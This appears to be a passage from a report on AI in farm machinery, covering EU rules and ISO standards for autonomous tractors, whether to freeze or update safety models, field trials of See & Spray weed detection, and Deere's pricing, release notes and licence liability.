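The AI Act's main duties never applied directly to tractors under Regulation 167/2013. The Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it next writes rules on AI safety components for tractors, but it has no deadline like the one for machinery. The same person detector could therefore be subject to different rules on a driverless tractor than on a driverless weeding robot.

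### Standards for farm machines

ISO 18497, one of two families of international standards that give engineers more detail, covers automated farm machinery. In 2024, four parts replaced its 2018 edition. They cover design principles, obstacle protection systems, zones for autonomous work, and methods of verification and validation. The part on zones is relevant to the premise that the tractor stays within its limits, and the parts on obstacle protection and validation are relevant to the tests.

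ISO 25119 covers the safety-related parts of control systems in tractors and farm machines. Engineers rate a hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. The rating determines how reliable the electronics must be and how carefully the software must be developed. This works well for faults such as a broken wire or a programming error, but a person detector can miss someone in a rain suit even when every component and line of code works as designed.

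ISO 21448 requires makers of road vehicles to show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable. Abrecht and colleagues note that it also requires them to monitor vehicles in use, to check their risk estimate and find new risks as the surroundings change. A tractor maker could do the same without waiting for the delegated acts.

### Should a safety model be frozen?

One argument for freezing a model after approval is that test results apply only to the weights that were tested. Even a slightly retrained model can miss people whom the old one detected, so three thousand faultless trials of the old model don't show that the new one is safe. Freezing also means that investigators know exactly which software ran on the day of an accident, and that operators can learn the model's weak points.

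The AI Act gives manufacturers another reason not to change a model. High-risk systems already on the market before the new duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. New units of the same type and model are also exempt if the design stays the same. If the delegated acts for machinery copied this rule, a manufacturer that retrained its person detector might take on duties that a competitor with an older model avoided, depending on whether new weights count as a change of design.

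Those who favour updates reply that conditions on a farm keep changing even when the model is frozen. If a manufacturer learns that its detector misses people in rain suits and has a model that detects them, they argue, withholding that model would leave workers exposed to a known risk in order to keep the old test results valid.

Retraining can recover a great deal of lost accuracy, at least in simulation. Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues (2024), in *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System*, trained one detector on ordinary images of simulated traffic signs and another on a mixture that included night, rain, fog and tilted signs. On images with such changes, the first detector's average precision was 58.27% and the second's was 97.5%. The test used only four images of each of eight signs. The second detector also had more training images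 (4,296 against 1,613), which may explain part of its advantage. It had trained on the same kinds of change that appeared in the test, whereas a tractor may encounter changes that nobody has simulated.

The choice depends on how fast the frozen model gets worse and how likely an update is to contain a serious hidden fault. Take the fleet with 20,000 encounters a season. Suppose the frozen detector's miss rate has drifted from 0.05% to 0.08%, which means 16 missed people. A good update would bring this back to 10, but a faulty one with a miss rate of 1% would miss 200. If *q* is the probability that the released update is faulty, updating is better when

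$$10(1-q)+200q < 16$$

or when *q* is below about 3%. Testing can reduce that probability sharply. The faulty detector would have a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a miss, but only about one chance in 23,000 of passing 1,000. If the fault appeared only in conditions that the trials left out, however, more trials of the same kind would not find it.

These numbers favour a compromise between the two positions. Each released model stays fixed and does not learn in the field, and the manufacturer replaces it only with a version that has passed its own trials and a staged release. While engineers prepare that version, they can tighten the operating limits to exclude the conditions in which the old model fails. Defenders of freezing would still object that planned updates make approval routine, and that assessors may end up checking only whether the manufacturer followed its plan, not whether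 the trials still match conditions on the farm. That objection applies equally to a frozen model, because its trials also become older each year.

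## What farmers can know about a model that changes

A farmer who uses a camera sprayer depends on a model that nobody on the farm can inspect. Reliability is how often the machine is right, for example the share of weeds it hits. Trust is whether people depend on it, and trustworthiness is whether they have good reason to.

An update or a new season can change one of these without the others. If a new weed species lowers recall in May, the farmer will probably go on trusting the sprayer until the surviving weeds are visible. If the manufacturer installs a new model over the winter, the sprayer may hit as many weeds as before, but the farmer has experience only with the old model. Trust can also fall for a bad reason, as when a herbicide-resistant weed survives a direct hit and the farmer blames the cameras.

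If a farmer checked 1,000 weeds last year and found that the sprayer had hit 950, last year's hit rate was 95%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. If updates and changes of season typically move the rate by four points (one standard deviation), this year's rate could plausibly be as low as 87%. Checking 100 weeds this June would narrow that range more than checking 10,000 instead of 1,000 last year would have, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from changes since then.

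### Field trials of See & Spray

The most detailed hit rates come from Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial Sprayer Efficiency for Application Success on Targeted Weeds*. In 2022 they ran 11 experiments in corn, cotton and soybean in five American states, and analysed 7,164 weeds. They staked and measured individual weeds before spraying and put blue dye in the tank, so a weed without dye was one the sprayer had missed.

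The sensitivity setting mattered most. It has five levels, and it determines how confident the model must be before a nozzle opens. These are the estimated hit rates for small pigweeds (Palmer amaranth and waterhemp), 2.5 cm tall and wide, between soybean rows:

| Sensitivity | Confidence needed in 2022 | Small pigweeds hit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.4 | 91.1% |
| Medium | 0.7 | 73.3% |
| Lowest | 0.9 | 53.2% |

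Larger weeds and some other species were easier to hit. Even at the lowest setting, the machine hit 84.4% of median-sized morningglories. The paper's abstract gives a range of 98.0% to 48.3% for pigweeds, which overstates how well the highest setting performed. By the paper's odds ratio, 98.0% corresponds to a threshold of zero, at which the machine sprays the whole plot.

A hit doesn't prove that the model recognised the weed, because several nozzles open for each detection and their wide spray can reach a neighbouring weed that the model missed. These figures therefore probably overstate recall. The trial was also not fully independent. Deere and Blue River paid for it, Blue River engineered the test sprayer, and three of the 12 authors work at Blue River. Still, the results for the lower settings are unflattering, and a company seeking good publicity would be unlikely to choose them.

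A second trial followed the same soybean plots in Arkansas from 2022 to 2024. Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025), in *Weed Population Impacts Using Targeted Herbicide Applications with See & Spray™*, compared spraying everything with targeted spraying at the highest and lowest settings:

| Three-year result | Everything sprayed | Highest setting | Lowest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer amaranth left at harvest, per hectare | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
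| Increase in Palmer amaranth germinating from soil samples, per square metre | 783 | 1,077 | 2,246 |
| Cost of spraying after emergence, per hectare | $227 | $141 | $119 |
| Soybean yield, kg per hectare | 4,220 | 4,350 | 4,480 |

A farmer who judged by costs and yields would have chosen the lowest setting. But on those plots, the number of weeds at spraying time rose from 867 per hectare in the first year to 11,300 in the third. The researchers call the growth in the store of weed seeds unacceptable. The University of Arkansas System Division of Agriculture's *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* reports that, in a field trial, the lowest setting could offer a quick return on investment, but a quick return does not show that the weeds are under control.

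The team changed the detection model each year to match the one on commercial sprayers. The share of weeds missed did not differ significantly between years, which is mildly reassuring. But the weather and the weeds also changed, so a better model could have offset the effect of a harder season. Blue River part-funded this trial too.

In a university trial in Nebraska, described in Science Societies' *Targeted weed management with precision sprayers in corn and soybean*, researchers estimated weed control by eye 21 days after spraying. At the highest setting, See & Spray controlled 92% of waterhemp in soybean, compared with 91% when the team sprayed everything.

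The best account from a working operator is Sprayers 101's *Green-on-Green in Ontario*. In 2025, contractor Todd Frey used See & Spray Premium, the single-tank version, on a 125-acre corn field of his own. The machine sprayed 25.8% of the field. At the rates Frey charges customers, the job would have cost C$3,508, even with a stronger dose of herbicide, compared with C$4,139 for spraying the whole field. The C$631 saving was only slightly more than the technology fee of about C$560. The account includes no count of surviving weeds and no fully sprayed strip for comparison, so it doesn't show how reliable the machine was.

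### Whether the results still describe the machines on sale

| Evidence | Crop and setting | Machine | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state trial | Corn, cotton and soybean; three settings | Small test sprayer with ten nozzles | 2022 models |
| Arkansas trial | Soybean; highest and lowest | Small test sprayer with ten nozzles | Commercial models of 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Nebraska trial | Soybean; highest | See & Spray | 2022 and 2023 seasons |
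| Ontario field | Corn; medium | See & Spray Premium | 2025 season, version not given |

None of this evidence covers See & Spray Gen 2, which Deere introduced for model year 2027. *Deere Introduces See & Spray Gen 2* (Miller, 2026) reports that it has upgraded cameras, three processors, down from as many as ten in earlier machines, and a top speed of 16 miles per hour instead of 15. Deere also moved the four centre cameras to the front, away from the dust behind the tyres. The new cameras can reportedly identify nearly four times as many weeds down to a quarter of an inch across.

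In a 2022 test by Avent and colleagues, Deere's system missed about a quarter of small pigweeds at the medium setting, although Josh Ladd, a Deere marketing manager, told Miller, "It's not that the previous system was missing weeds." Deere has updated the software since the test, and Avent and colleagues say their figures may underestimate current performance, but nobody has published the same test on a newer version.

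Deere still sells Premium as a kit for older sprayers, so farmers can buy the hardware described in the Ontario account, though it probably runs newer software now. On its page for the kit, *See & Spray™ Premium Precision Upgrade*, Deere claims a hit rate "comparable to traditional broadcast spraying" but gives no number.

### Settings and release notes

According to Koenig Equipment, a dealer, the operator uses controls in the cab to choose a sensitivity from 1 to 5, the size of the area to spray around each weed, and whether the machine should spray everything or nothing if a fault occurs. A status screen shows green for each working camera and processor, but green does not mean that the model recognises the weeds in the field.

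The screen shows neither the confidence threshold nor the expected hit rate. Avent and colleagues warn that Deere may change the thresholds within a year, depending on performance or savings in its internal tests. If the medium threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.8, then under their model the hit rate for small pigweeds would fall from 73% to about 64%, but the setting on the screen would look the same.

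Deere's published notes don't show farmers how an update changes detection accuracy. John Deere (2025) describes that season's free update by its new features, such as spraying weeds that stand above the crop and working in narrower corn rows. John Deere's *Software Update 24-1 Release Notes* for the in-cab display list bug fixes and new screens but nothing about detection accuracy. Deere does not appear to publish separate notes for the detection model.

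Useful notes would give hit rates for the old and new models by crop, weed, size and setting. Avent and colleagues suggest going further: the operator would enter a weed size, and the software would choose a threshold that gives at least a 90% chance of hitting weeds of that size, which the farmer could check.

### Who notices a decline first

Deere is better placed to notice a problem that affects many farms. Under the 2024 licence terms (John Deere, 2023), it may collect data from connected machines, and it can compare machines across regions. But it will find missed weeds only if people also label images the model was confident about.

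The farmer is better placed to notice a problem on one farm, but usually does so weeks later and without knowing the cause. A weed found after spraying may have escaped the spray, resisted the herbicide or come up later. People also overlook weeds. In Frey's field, the cameras found many hidden in old crop residue.

A farmer could use the researchers' method to narrow down the cause. Dye in the tank shows immediately which weeds the spray missed. If just as many weeds survive in a strip that was sprayed in full, the detector is probably not at fault. Checking a few dozen weeds would be enough to reveal a collapse in performance, but noticing a five-point fall takes about 170.

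From 2027, See & Spray machines will also map weed pressure on every pass. Ladd told AgWeb that such data are a powerful sign of whether a farmer's decisions are having the intended effect. However, the map comes from the same cameras and presumably the same model, so a weed that the model misclassifies as crop would be missing from the map too. The map should be more useful for finding weeds that the sprayer missed because they were small, since they will be larger on the next pass.

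### A fee for ground left unsprayed

The 2024 licence charged for every acre on which See & Spray was active, at a rate that depended on the crop. In 2025 Deere began charging only for ground that the machine passes over without spraying. John Deere's *Getting Started with See & Spray™ Premium* gives the price as $5 an acre in a growing crop. If *A* is the number of acres covered and *s* the share sprayed, then

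$$\text{fee} = \$5 \times A\,(1-s)$$

When the sprayer misses a weed, it leaves that ground unsprayed, and the farmer pays the same fee for it as for bare soil. In the Arkansas trial, the first targeted pass sprayed an average of 57.9% of the ground at the highest setting and 41.3% at the lowest. On 1,000 acres, the fees would be $2,105 at the highest setting and $2,935 at the lowest. Deere would therefore earn 39% more on that pass at the lowest setting, which left four times as many Palmer amaranth plants at harvest as the highest.

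Farmers can't detect a fall in recall from the fee alone, because fewer weeds and more missed weeds both raise the fee and lower the herbicide bill. Judging by the pricing formula, Deere earns slightly more in the short run when a detector misses weeds, but there is no public evidence that Deere has adjusted a model or threshold for this reason. The formula also gives Deere a reason to reduce false detections, as farmers want, because each one on clean ground lowers the fee.

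Deere has a strong reason to keep weed control good because poor control loses customers. One promotion, reported in AgWeb's *Call Your Dealer*, gives farmers the Premium kit free if they use it on 500 acres of crops in the first year. If half that ground goes unsprayed, the fees come to $1,250. The Arkansas researchers price the upgrade at $40,000 to $80,000, so Deere needs those farmers to keep using it for years.

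However, that incentive may act slowly. On the Arkansas plots, the setting that controlled weeds worst was also the cheapest and had the highest yield for three years, so a customer might have been satisfied with it until the weeds built up.

Farmers can avoid the per-acre fee by paying $28,000 for unlimited use, which equals the fee on 5,600 unsprayed acres. Deere then earns nothing extra when the machine misses a weed. For farmers who pay by the acre, Ladd promised, "If See & Spray doesn't save you money, you don't pay." But the small print defines savings as reduced spray volume only, so a farmer whose herbicide costs $4 an acre would save $4 on each unsprayed acre and still owe the $5 fee.

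### Crops and regions with few images

A manufacturer that trains on customers' images learns most about the places where it has the most customers. See & Spray first worked in corn, soybean and cotton, and Avent and colleagues found no significant difference in hit rates among the three. John Deere's *See & Spray Gen 2* lists seven newer crops, including wheat and barley, where the system targets only broad-leaved weeds. A wheat grower can tell from this not to rely on the machine for ryegrass.

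The list does not show how well the training set covers a crop in each region, and a high average recall can hide poor results in regions where the company has few customers. Farmers in those regions also have fewer neighbours with the same machine to ask. If poor results keep other farmers there from buying it, the company will keep receiving few images from those regions.

Reluctance to share data can widen the gap. Club of Bologna's *AI in Agricultural Engineering* lists both this reluctance and biased datasets as obstacles to farm AI. The imbalance is greater worldwide, because agricultural research has concentrated on wheat, rice and maize and produced much less data on crops such as cassava and quinoa. Datasets also seldom include fields where several crops grow together, as in many Indigenous farming systems. A model trained on single-crop rows might treat one of these crops as a weed.

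### Who pays when an update fails

The 2024 licence suggests that the farmer would bear most of the loss. It allowed Deere to update the software during the season to keep it compatible or improve it. As far as the law permits, Deere disclaimed all warranties except any in the separate software licences, including any warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. Where the law imposes a warranty but lets Deere limit the remedy, Deere could choose to replace the goods, supply the service again or pay the cost of doing so. The licence did not limit liability for gross negligence, for injuries caused by Deere's negligence or under product liability statutes. Later licences may differ.

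Suppose that after an update, the machine misses so many weeds on 200 acres of soybeans that the farmer loses three bushels an acre. At $10 a bushel, the loss is $6,000, not counting the seed those weeds add to the soil. If the machine left half the ground unsprayed, the fee for the pass was $500, so a free repeat of the service would cover little of the damage.

A farmer who hires a contractor may find it harder to get a remedy. Under the 2024 licence, only the parties can enforce its terms, so the farmer would probably have to claim against the contractor, who may have had no say in the update.

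Either of them would also need evidence that the update caused the loss, rather than resistance, weather or a poor choice of setting. The best test would be to run the old and new models on images of that field, which only the manufacturer can do. The EU's rules on logging software versions apply to safety software and would not help with missed weeds. A licence could require the manufacturer to give customers a record of model versions and thresholds, keep a sample of images from each field until harvest, and let farmers postpone an update until the season ends.
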